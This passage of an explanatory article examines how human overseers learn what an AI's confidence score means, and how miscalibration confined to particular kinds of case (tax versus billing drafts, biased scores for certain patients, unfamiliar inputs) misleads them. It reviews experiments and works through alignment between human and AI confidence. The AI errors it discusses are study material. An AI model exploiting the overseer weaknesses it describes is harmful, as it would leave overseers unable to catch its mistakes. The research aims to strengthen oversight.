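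A reviewer who gave errors twice the weight of successes would drift below face value. Considering baseline trust alone, the drift would stop at *v* = 0.82, where 0.9 × (1 − *v*) = 2 × 0.1 × *v*. The reviewer would then rate tax drafts correctly but underrate billing drafts by 16 points. Extra weight on errors can protect an overseer in the overconfident regime, but it doesn't help the overseer tell the regimes apart.

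To correct both errors, the reviewer has to notice that topic matters and keep a separate curve for each topic. Taking the score at face value then gives an average prediction error of −0.08 on tax and +0.08 on billing, and each curve can move towards the truth as the curve did in the dot experiment.

This would take far more than 50 drafts. If half of them were about tax, a reviewer who took the score at face value would expect 2.5 errors in those 25 drafts and would find 4.5 on average. Chance alone typically moves that count up or down by 1.5 or more. With 100 tax drafts, the reviewer would expect 10 errors and find 18 on average, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. For a rare kind of question, collecting that many drafts might take months.

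People also learn more slowly than the evidence allows. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI for three tasks. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next one.

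Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule. For example, if someone believes the AI is 80% accurate and gives that belief as much weight as nine earlier answers, one wrong answer should lower the estimate by 0.8/10, or 8 percentage points, to 72%. At the rate Biswas and colleagues measured, it would fall only to about 76%.

The three tasks had different names, screens and tutorials, which gave participants good reason to form separate beliefs about each. They only partly did so. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. A reviewer whose tax and billing drafts arrive in one queue, with the same mark, has much less help in forming separate beliefs about the two.

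### When the truth comes late or not at all

All this assumes that overseers find out which answers were right. Most experiments on human-AI decisions don't tell participants. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 such studies in which only six gave outcome feedback. At work, overseers may find out late, as with investment advice, or never. If they accept an answer without checking it, they may not discover that it was wrong.

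Without feedback, people may not notice even an assistant that is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer. For some students it was right about all of the first four questions, and for others it was wrong about all four. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students adopted its answer to that last question:

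| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the best test, because it randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. Each student had answered the last question correctly and with great confidence, so everyone who switched ended up with a wrong answer. The difference between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be chance, but four questions with feedback were enough to produce a large gap.

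These assistants showed no confidence score, so the experiments test how people learn about an assistant as a whole. The results are still relevant to confidence that is wrong only in particular kinds of case. If students couldn't tell four right answers from four wrong ones without feedback, an overseer is unlikely to notice the difference between 98% and 82%.

The design made the students' task harder than usual, though, because they couldn't judge the assistant by how often it agreed with them. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two, and the assistant agreed with the student on exactly two.

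People do use agreement in this way when they can. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel sure about. Three versions of the model were each right on 70% of these cases, but one agreed with the majority view on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on all.

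Participants never learned whether they or the model was right. They then saw ten less obvious cases, on which all three versions of the model gave identical advice. Participants whose model had agreed with them most switched to its advice more often than those whose model had agreed least, and the trend was the same for good and bad advice. They also wrongly thought their model was more accurate.

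Agreement is a sensible test of an AI on questions the overseer can answer. A reviewer who knows billing will agree with nearly all the billing drafts and conclude that the AI is good, but that agreement isn't evidence of how well it handles tax. Lu and Yin warn that people may overgeneralise in this way when a model's performance differs between kinds of data.

Telling overseers a model's overall accuracy doesn't correct a score that misleads only on some kinds of case. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then followed that figure, and their past agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. Such a figure would help if the model were worse than it seems on every kind of case. But the reviewer would learn that 90% of the drafts marked 90% were right, which is true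 and would make the tax drafts look safer than they are.

Delayed feedback makes it harder to trace a bad outcome to its cause. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command aircraft in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then got a final score. They changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often misjudged which decisions had caused the bad result and tended to blame one of the advisers. The study is small and had no group with immediate feedback, so it can't show how much of the misjudgement came from the delay.

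For an overseer, the equivalent would be a customer who complains in March about advice given the previous autumn. By then the reviewer may have forgotten the draft's topic or its confidence score, and needs both to correct the right curve.

Learning to correct a score also depends on its errors staying the same. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that people form their view of an AI's competence over many interactions, and that developers who update the AI need to keep it compatible with what its users expect. On the law-school logic questions described earlier, for example, GPT-4o was overconfident and GPT-o3 was underconfident. An overseer who had learned to distrust GPT-4o on logic would have to unlearn this after switching to GPT-o3, even though the confidence display might look the same.

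## Experiments in which the AI fails in one kind of case

People who learn what a confidence score means by seeing outcomes rely on it meaning the same thing in every case. In several experiments its meaning changed because the AI failed for a short time, on one topic, or with one group of patients.

### A short run of confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study how trust changes over time. In each of 60 rounds, a participant saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The participant judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions were about made-up facts, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and could judge them only by the AI's stated confidence.

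A control group of 39 people saw 60 ordinary answers, about 70% of them right. Another 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones. On average, the control group bet 7 cents and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly.

The 78% probably includes the five misleading answers themselves, which almost anyone relying on the score would have misjudged. The same people did better than that in later rounds, as the next table shows. It also covers groups that saw one, three, seven or nine confident mistakes:

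| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to round 40 | Correct judgements, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgements, after round 40 | Earnings from round 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
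| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

After round 40, people who had seen five confident mistakes were judging answers almost as well as the control group, but they were still betting 1.5 cents less. They were betting on their own judgement of the answer, so a low bet means they doubted they could tell right answers from wrong ones. This doubt reduced their winnings, because someone who is right 90% of the time gains 8 cents a round on average by betting 10 cents, but only about 4 cents by betting 5.3.

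A few confident mistakes made people more cautious for the rest of the session. Exaggerated confidence helped Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants, but this result adds to the doubt that it would still help people who see outcomes.

### Uniform miscalibration with a bad spell added

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary answers calibrated, but the rule that generated them did not make them so. Each right answer got a random confidence between 45% and 85%, and each wrong answer got one between 20% and 55%. With 70% of the answers right, the scores had these meanings:

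| Confidence shown | Share of ordinary answers | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 21% | 0% |
| 45% to 55% | 26% | 67% |
| Above 55% | 53% | 100% |

An ordinary answer shown at 60% was certain to be right, so the AI was underconfident by 40 percentage points. The rule implies an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.27 for the ordinary answers. The paper reports 0.29 for the control group, though it prints the figure as a percentage.

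The control group's score was therefore uniformly miscalibrated, but it separated right answers from wrong ones very well (the AUROC of the ordinary scores works out at 0.96). People easily learned to correct for the miscalibration, as in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. The best anyone could expect from the score was about 91% correct judgements, by accepting every answer at 45% or above and rejecting the rest, and the control group matched this with 92%.

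The five confident mistakes created a separate regime in rounds 11 to 15, where an answer shown at 80% confidence was always wrong, although it was always right in ordinary rounds. The ECE of the scores this group saw was 0.28, almost the same as for the control group, so the experiment comes close to comparing uniform miscalibration with regime-dependent miscalibration of the same average size. The group that saw the confident mistakes did worse, and from round 19 onwards it earned about a quarter less than the control group, even though the scores by then meant the same in both groups.

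The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confident mistakes, because the AI also made more errors overall in the group that saw them. Its expected accuracy over the 60 rounds was 70% for the control group and 64% for the group with five confident mistakes. Some of the lost trust may have come from the extra wrong answers, whatever their confidence. Another group that saw five extra wrong answers with low confidence would have separated the two effects.

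The loss of trust was also more reasonable than it may seem. By the end of round 15, a typical participant had seen two or three correct ordinary answers with confidence of 70% or more, and five confident mistakes. High-confidence answers had therefore been right only about a third of the time, and nobody had told participants that the bad spell was over. By round 60, about 14 of the 19 answers shown at 70% or more (74%) would have been right. This was close to their average confidence of 79% because underconfidence in the ordinary rounds had nearly cancelled out overconfidence in the bad spell. Someone who kept a single tally for high scores would have found them roughly accurate, as the reviewer did with the 90% mark.

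Underconfidence also harmed people's performance. Another 40 people saw the AI give five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%, a range in which its answers were ordinarily nearly always wrong. Their bets fell less than those of people who saw confident mistakes, but their earnings after the five answers were almost as low, at 4.2 cents a round compared with 4.0 after confident mistakes and 5.2 in the control group. An overseer whose AI is overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others may perform worse because of both errors, even if only the confident mistakes noticeably damage trust.

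People's bets seem to have depended more on what they had already seen than on the confidence score in front of them. Dhuliawala and colleagues trained statistical models to predict each bet. Guessing the same amount every time gave an average error of 3.2 cents. A model given only the AI's current confidence had an average error of 2.9 cents, and one also given the participant's history had an average error of 2.0 cents. Some of that improvement may come from habit, since people who bet heavily at the start may keep doing so.

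### The spread of distrust between kinds of case

Unlike a temporary run of mistakes, an AI's poor performance on one topic recurs whenever that topic comes up. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore mixed maths and trivia questions and had the AI make confident mistakes on only one of the two. The mistakes were in maths for 31 people and in trivia for another 31.

The researchers compared each person's bets before and after the AI's mistakes. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other type. People took the type of question into account, but more than half of the drop carried over to questions on which the AI had made no such mistakes.

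This habit of generalising helps when miscalibration is uniform. If the AI is overconfident about everything, a confident mistake in maths is good evidence that it is overconfident about trivia too, and people who generalise their distrust will learn to adjust its stated confidence sooner. When miscalibration is regime-dependent, the same habit causes errors. Suppose the reviewer takes 90% confidence at face value, and a run of bad tax drafts lowers their estimate for tax to the correct 82%. If their estimate for billing fell in the same proportion as the bets did, it would drop to about 85%, when it should rise to 98%. The reviewer would then waste time checking billing drafts that are nearly all right.

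Trust can spread between tasks, just as distrust can. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, and those opinions mattered more than their confidence in themselves when they decided whether to hand a task to the AI. The spread of trust is more dangerous for oversight than the spread of distrust, because the AI's good record on billing could lead the reviewer to accept tax drafts that need checking.

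The display told Dhuliawala's participants which type each question was, and maths and trivia also look quite different. Many overseers lack this advantage. Labelling questions by subject would help little when the kinds of case cut across subjects, as they do in Qwen3-8B's answers. If people transfer more than half of their distrust between labelled types, they will probably transfer more when nothing marks the difference.

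### Confidence that is misplaced on single answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect of miscalibration. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right, so most participants had little knowledge with which to check the AI's answers.

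The researchers classed each piece of advice by whether its label matched the outcome:

- On eight puzzles, the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. They called this advice calibrated.
- On seven, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. They called this miscalibrated.
- On the other five, it had medium confidence.

Seeing the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the "calibrated" puzzles and by 2 points on the "miscalibrated" ones. Participants tended to follow high-confidence advice even when it was wrong. When the AI was right with low confidence and a participant had started with a wrong answer, the odds of rejecting the advice were about six times the odds of accepting it. When the AI was right with high confidence, the odds of rejecting the advice were about half the odds of accepting it.

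These effects are strong, but they don't measure calibration, which is a property of groups of answers, not of single answers. The scheme separates answers where confidence was high and the answer right, or low and the answer wrong, from answers where the reverse was true. That is closer to measuring discrimination.

The reviewer's drafts show why this matters for regimes. All 200 carry high confidence, so the 180 right ones would count as calibrated and the 20 wrong ones as miscalibrated. If a developer then corrected the display to show 98% on billing and 82% on tax, the regime-dependent error would disappear. But the same 20 drafts would still count as miscalibrated if both numbers still counted as high.

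All the participants used the same AI, and its confidence labels were a poor guide overall. On the 15 puzzles labelled high or low confidence, the label correctly indicated whether the AI was right eight times, hardly better than chance. The study therefore compares cases in which a weak signal happened to help with cases in which it happened to mislead, rather than people who had a well-calibrated AI with people who had a badly calibrated one.

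The puzzles may also explain part of the difference. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each. If the answers to the eight "calibrated" puzzles were easier to recognise once someone pointed them out, accuracy would have risen more on those puzzles whatever the labels were. The confidence interval for the gain, from 18 to 23 points, reflects variation among the 184 people, not how the result would change with 15 different puzzles.

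One result suggests that the puzzles did matter. Fregosi and colleagues measured automation bias by comparing how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept it. The value, which is higher when there is more bias, was 0.46 for high confidence, 0.14 for low and 0.07 for medium. If only the label had mattered, the value for medium confidence should have fallen between the other two. Chance could also explain why medium was lowest, since the margins of error for low and medium confidence overlap.

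Usefulness ratings from Fregosi and colleagues' study are weak evidence that overseers can sense when an AI's confidence is misplaced. Participants rated "calibrated" advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 on a four-point scale compared with 2.09, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest this is because participants sensed misplaced confidence. But they also rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. If more of the "calibrated" advice carried high confidence, that alone could have produced the 0.12 gap.

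The experiment supports the view that people act on confidence when they can't judge the answer themselves. The puzzles were so hard that people often had no strategy except to follow the label. An overseer in the same position would be badly misled in cases where the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, though that is a more extreme failure than the 8-point error in the tax drafts.

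### An AI biased for particular patients

In a University of Michigan experiment, the AI's failures concerned identifiable groups of patients, much like failures in one particular kind of case. The university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and their colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The patients had acute respiratory failure, meaning that their lungs could no longer keep their blood gases at safe levels. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination of these.

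The Hospitalist, a news magazine for hospital doctors, reports that each clinician worked through nine written cases. The first two had no AI advice, the next six did, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases showed predictions from a standard model, and the other three showed predictions from a biased one.

The AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be a cause of the patient's condition. According to the trial registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, each clinician met one of three biases:

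| Diagnosis affected | Patients for whom the biased AI always gave it a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Aged 80 or older |
| Heart failure | Body mass index of 30 or more |
| COPD | X-ray altered by an image filter |

The other two diagnoses kept their standard scores, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of prediction they were seeing.

Clinicians working alone made 73% of these judgements correctly. The standard AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but the biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have, an error that a score that is always high would encourage.

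An average over three diagnoses probably understates the effect on the one where the AI was biased. If clinicians judged the other two as well as they had without AI, the whole loss fell on a third of the judgements, and their accuracy on the affected diagnosis dropped by about 34 points.

Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap laid over the chest X-ray to show which areas had influenced the AI. For the biased predictions, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant areas, and the pneumonia score for patients over 80, for example, appeared to depend on low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the AI, but they didn't. The biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw explanations. That was about 2 points less than among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

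A visible difference between kinds of case may help overseers only when they can also compare the AI's results on each kind. Dhuliawala's participants had simple labels, "maths" and "trivia", and learned the right answer after every round. A heatmap over the wrong part of an X-ray can also be a sign of the kind of case the AI gets wrong, but clinicians have to work out what it means. The Michigan clinicians had only three biased cases each, too few to reveal a pattern even if they had suspected one.

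The experiment shows that experienced professionals can follow a score that is badly wrong for one group of patients. It can't show how much of the harm came from misplaced confidence. A score of 90 for pneumonia is both a prediction that the patient has it and a statement of how likely that is, so the biased AI gave worse predictions as well as worse confidence. The experiment also didn't compare this AI with one whose scores were too high for every patient.

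In a later experiment on the effect of ordinary errors, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with the same three conditions. The AI again gave scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers had adjusted so that 50 was the dividing line for every condition. Clinicians without AI advice made 62% of the difficult treatment decisions correctly. When they saw the AI's wrong scores for those decisions, their accuracy fell to 50%.

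That loss of 12 points is much smaller than the estimated 34 for the biased diagnosis. This may be because the biased AI always gave the affected diagnosis a high score, while an ordinary error can be just on the wrong side of 50. If so, wrong scores do more harm the more extreme they are. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one concerns diagnosis and the other treatment, and the 34 depends on an assumption about the other two diagnoses.

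Half of the clinicians in the later experiment saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading scores. Jabbour and colleagues had used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which no hospital could do in practice. Even so, hiding the scores only partly restored clinicians' accuracy. It also made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated than when they had no AI, especially if they had never used AI in their work. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition, but some may still have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have it.

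### Reliance on unfamiliar inputs

An AI often does worse on inputs unlike those in its training data, and people may notice this without a score. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this by training models on only part of each data set. Two of the tasks were to predict whether a defendant in the United States would break the terms of pretrial release and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The third was to identify someone's profession from a short online biography.

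| Task | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Fall in AI accuracy on unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Defendants aged 25 or over | Under 25 | About 10 points |
| Reoffending | Defendants aged 26 or over | Under 26 | About 10 points |
| Profession | Biographies of 281 characters or more | Shorter biographies | About 7 points |

Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases with the AI's help. On familiar defendants, the AI was right 68% of the time in the release task and 66% in the reoffending task, while people alone were right about 61% and 60%. A drop of 10 points therefore removed the AI's advantage and made following it a poor policy.

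In both tasks about defendants, people agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions, as good overseers would be. In the profession task, however, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate.

The length of the biographies may explain the difference. A short biography gives both the reader and the AI less information, so people may have relied on the AI because they were less sure themselves. By contrast, participants saw the same seven facts about defendants under 25 as about older ones, such as the number of previous arrests, so they could judge both groups equally well. A kind of case is especially dangerous when the same missing information weakens both the AI and the overseer.

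Participants who relied less on the AI for young defendants may not have recognised that the AI was unfamiliar with them. They may have disagreed with it because of their own views about young people and crime. Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits to make the AI's accuracy differ as much as possible between familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the contrast may be sharper than in ordinary use.

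They also tested a display that let people change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. People found it useful, but their decisions didn't improve. In the tasks about defendants, they were more likely to focus on features such as age and race and less likely to identify the features that most affected the model's predictions. Like the Michigan heatmaps, the display didn't make people better at spotting the AI's errors.

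None of the displays included a confidence score, so the study is evidence about how people react to a drop in accuracy. It did not test whether a steady "90%" on both kinds of case would have made them less careful with the unfamiliar ones. A score that reflects how familiar an input is may help. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), people who used such a score learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, most successfully with images.

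### What a direct comparison would require

None of these experiments isolates the effect of confidence whose accuracy depends on the kind of case, because each also changed something else. Dhuliawala's bad spell added wrong answers, Fregosi's two sets of advice belonged to different puzzles, and the bias in the Michigan experiment changed the predictions themselves. Fregosi and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work in human-computer interaction on the risks of miscalibrated scores, but Li and colleagues had already run photo experiments that changed the AI's confidence while holding its accuracy at 70%. Those experiments moved all the scores up or down together, rather than only those for one kind of case.

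A direct comparison would combine the two approaches, giving every group the same answers from the same AI and changing only the scores. The earlier example of easier and harder answers could serve as a design, with 70 easier and 30 harder answers for each participant and the same costs for checks and missed errors. One group would see accurate scores, another display U and a third display R. The arithmetic from that example gives these expected losses:

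| Display | Takes the scores at face value | Has learned what each score means | Has also learned to treat the two kinds of answer differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (95% and 70%) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| U (99% and 90%) | 125 | 80 | 80 |
| R (87.5%) | 125 | 125 | 80 |

The two faulty displays differ only in the middle column. Regime-dependent miscalibration is therefore worse for people who can learn what a score means but don't distinguish between kinds of case. It makes no difference to people who learn nothing about the scores, or to those who learn what a score means in each kind of case.

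Existing results suggest that many people would fall between the last two columns. Dhuliawala's control group learned within minutes what a badly miscalibrated score meant, and the groups given mixed questions partly distinguished maths from trivia. But some people might do worse than any column. Li and colleagues' participants became suspicious of good answers after a warning, and an overseer who reacted to errors by checking everything would lose 150 with any of the three displays.

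Feedback would give the U and R groups similar evidence that something was wrong. Both would find about nine errors among the 30 harder answers, while someone who trusted U's 90% would expect three and someone who trusted R's 87.5% would expect about four. But only R's users would have to sort the answers by kind themselves to notice the extra errors.

The experiment should therefore label each answer's kind for half of each group. If people with R did as well as people with U when the kinds were labelled, but worse when they weren't, the harm would come from the kinds being hidden. If people with R did worse in both cases, labelling the kinds would not be enough to remove the harm. The experiment would also need a stage without feedback, because the first column still applies to overseers who never learn the outcomes, and in that column U and R are equally harmful.

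## When a calibrated score conflicts with what the overseer knows

In the cost calculations for displays U and R, the overseer had little information except the score. Most overseers also read the output and form their own view of it. A reviewer who has dealt with customs claims for years may doubt a draft marked 90%, and then a calibrated score is no longer guaranteed to support good decisions when taken at face value.

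Calibration only guarantees the average accuracy of all outputs with the same score. Suppose the overseer doubts a quarter of the outputs shown at 80%. Those outputs could be right anywhere from 20% to 100% of the time, and the score would still be calibrated as long as the other three quarters brought the average to 80%. To decide about a doubted output, the overseer needs to know how often doubted outputs are right, which can't be determined from calibration alone.

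### A higher score that deserves less trust

Here is an invented set of 800 outputs, half shown at 60% and half at 80%. The overseer reads each output before seeing its score, and is either unsure about it or fairly confident that it is right:

| Confidence shown | Overseer's own view | Outputs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Unsure | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 60% | Confident | 200 | 110 | 55% |
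| 80% | Unsure | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| 80% | Confident | 300 | 276 | 92% |

Of the 400 outputs scored 60%, 240 are right, and of the 400 scored 80%, 320 are right, so both scores are calibrated. The overseer's view is also informative, since outputs they are confident about are right 77% of the time, compared with 58% for those they are unsure about.

Suppose accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, so the overseer should accept any output with more than a 50% chance of being right. When unsure about an output, they should accept it if it is scored 60%, because 65% of such outputs are right, and reject it if it is scored 80%, because only 44% are. With this policy, they get 572 of 800 decisions right. An overseer who takes the scores at face value accepts everything and gets 560 right.

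This pattern could arise if the overseer's doubts have different causes at different scores. When the AI's score is 60%, the reviewer might be unsure because the topic is unfamiliar, which is little evidence against the draft. When the score is 80%, the reviewer might know the topic but be unsure because they remember that a rule changed last month. If the AI has no information about the change, its score stays high.

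When the AI reports 80% confidence, that figure is 36 points too high in cases where the overseer is unsure and 12 points too low in cases where the overseer is confident. An audit of the AI alone would miss both errors, because they depend on what the overseer thinks.

The loss in this example is only 12 decisions in 800, and it depends on the cut-off. With the 85% cut-off from the earlier cost example, the overseer should accept only those outputs scored 80% that they are confident about, and anyone who trusts higher scores more could follow that rule. The conflict matters in this example only for cut-offs between 44% and 65%.

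### Why sensible overseers can't always do their best

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove in their 2023 paper that a calibrated score can prevent every sensible overseer from always making the best decisions. In their model, a person and an AI each assign a confidence to a claim, such as that a patient will benefit from a treatment or, in oversight, that an output is right. The person forms a view first, perhaps using information the AI lacks, then sees the AI's confidence and makes a yes-or-no decision.

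The proof assumes that a sensible person never becomes less willing to say yes when either confidence rises and everything else stays the same. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when both confidences are 70% would also do so when both are 80%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision policy with this property monotone.

They show that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability, yet every monotone policy is worse than the best possible policy. The proof requires only one case where the true probability falls from above the cut-off to below it as one of the confidences rises. In the example, this happens when the overseer is unsure and the score rises from 60% to 80%. The best policy in that case is to accept outputs scored 60% and reject those scored 80%, which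 no monotone policy can do. The best monotone policy in the example is to accept everything.

A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the result can hold even when the AI's confidence is the true probability given everything the AI can see. Such a score has no grouping loss among cases the AI can tell apart, but the person may know something that divides those cases further.

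The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not that they are common. Finding out how often they occur and how much harm they do requires data.

### Alignment with the overseer's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the true probability never falls when either confidence rises. Let *h* be the person's confidence and *b* the AI's. Leaving aside a small share of cases that the full definition exempts, alignment to within a tolerance α means that

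P(right | *h*, *b*) − P(right | *h*′, *b*′) ≤ α whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

Perfect alignment means α = 0. In the example, the largest violation is 65% − 44%, or 21 percentage points.

With perfect alignment, at least one monotone policy is as good as any policy that uses the two confidences. With imperfect alignment, the loss from using a monotone policy is limited. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best monotone policy loses at most 2.5α per decision. In the example, this limit is 0.525 but the actual loss is 0.015, so a large alignment error does not necessarily cause a large loss.

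Like AUROC, alignment depends only on the order of the scores, so uniform miscalibration that keeps them in the same order cannot create this kind of conflict. The overseer may need to learn a new cut-off, but higher confidence still means a higher chance of being right.

Regime-dependent miscalibration can create the conflict but doesn't have to. If the reviewer is confident about billing drafts and unsure about tax drafts, the 90% mark is aligned with their view, because the drafts they are confident about are right more often. An overseer with display R might likewise be unsure about exactly the 300 harder answers. Checking those would cut the cost from 1,250 to 800, even though every answer has the same score. Hidden regimes can therefore do little harm when the overseer is less confident about the harder cases. If the overseer were instead more confident about the harder answers, no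 monotone policy could pick them out for checking.

Alignment ensures that a good monotone policy exists, but people still have to find it. For example, the reviewer could be unsure about every tax draft and accept them all anyway because 90% looks high.

One way to achieve alignment is to make the score multicalibrated, with groups defined by the overseer's own confidence. In the example, a score of 60% would become 65% for unsure overseers and 55% for confident ones, and a score of 80% would become 44% for unsure overseers and 92% for confident ones. An overseer who took these scores at face value would make the best decision every time. But the system needs to know how confident the overseer is before it can choose a score, so the overseer would have to judge each output first.

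### Alignment in four earlier tasks

To see whether misalignment occurs in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data that Vodrahalli and others had collected on paintings, sarcasm, city photos and incomes. They used 15,063 judgements by 471 Americans who believed the advice was 80% accurate. They grouped people's initial confidence into three levels and the advice into eight, giving up to 24 combinations for each task.

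The city task had only one violation of alignment between pairs of combinations. The income task had the most, and raising one or both confidences there could lower the chance of a positive outcome by as much as 30 points. The city task was also the only one in which people with advice had a higher AUROC than the advice alone.

This fits the theory, but four tasks that differ in many ways can't show that alignment was the reason. The size of the misalignment also predicted little about how people with advice performed relative to the advice alone. In the badly aligned income task, people with advice had an AUROC of 0.799, and the advice alone had 0.800. In the much better aligned painting task, people with advice reached 0.820, while the advice alone reached 0.867. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

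### The card game

Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, in which 703 people played a card game. About 100 people were in each of four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for adjusting the AI's scores. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, stated a confidence that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. The AI's confidence then appeared, and the player could revise both answers before seeing the card. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

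The AI's confidence took 12 values, and each value applied to two piles. One pile's share of red cards was above the AI's confidence, and the other's was below it by the same amount. The AI was therefore perfectly calibrated by design, even though its confidence was wrong for every pile.

Three groups had this same AI and the same types of pile, but the game chose the visible cards differently:

- One group saw an unbiased sample from each pile.
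- For another group, the game pushed the sample away from the AI's confidence. If the pile was redder than the AI indicated, each red card was four times as likely to appear as each black one.
- For the least aligned group, the game pulled the sample towards the AI's confidence. If the pile was redder than the AI indicated, each black card was four times as likely to appear as each red one.

Pulling the sample towards the AI's confidence breaks alignment because the redder of two piles with the same score tends to look less red. Players are then less confident in red where red is more likely.

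The researchers biased the cards to change alignment without changing the AI. Alignment depends on both the person's confidence and the AI's, so an experimenter can change it by shifting only the person's. Altering the AI's scores could also have altered their calibration or how well they separated red piles from black ones, and any difference between groups might have come from that.

A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the least aligned group, but with scores multicalibrated to players' own confidence. The researchers sorted earlier players' confidence into four levels and split the AI's scores into five bins at each level. They then replaced each score with the actual average share of red cards in its bin. The table combines the alignment errors with calibration figures from the preprint's appendix, where Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the scores against the games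 people played:

| Cards shown | AI's scores | Largest alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Pushed away from the AI's confidence | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Pulled towards the AI's confidence | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
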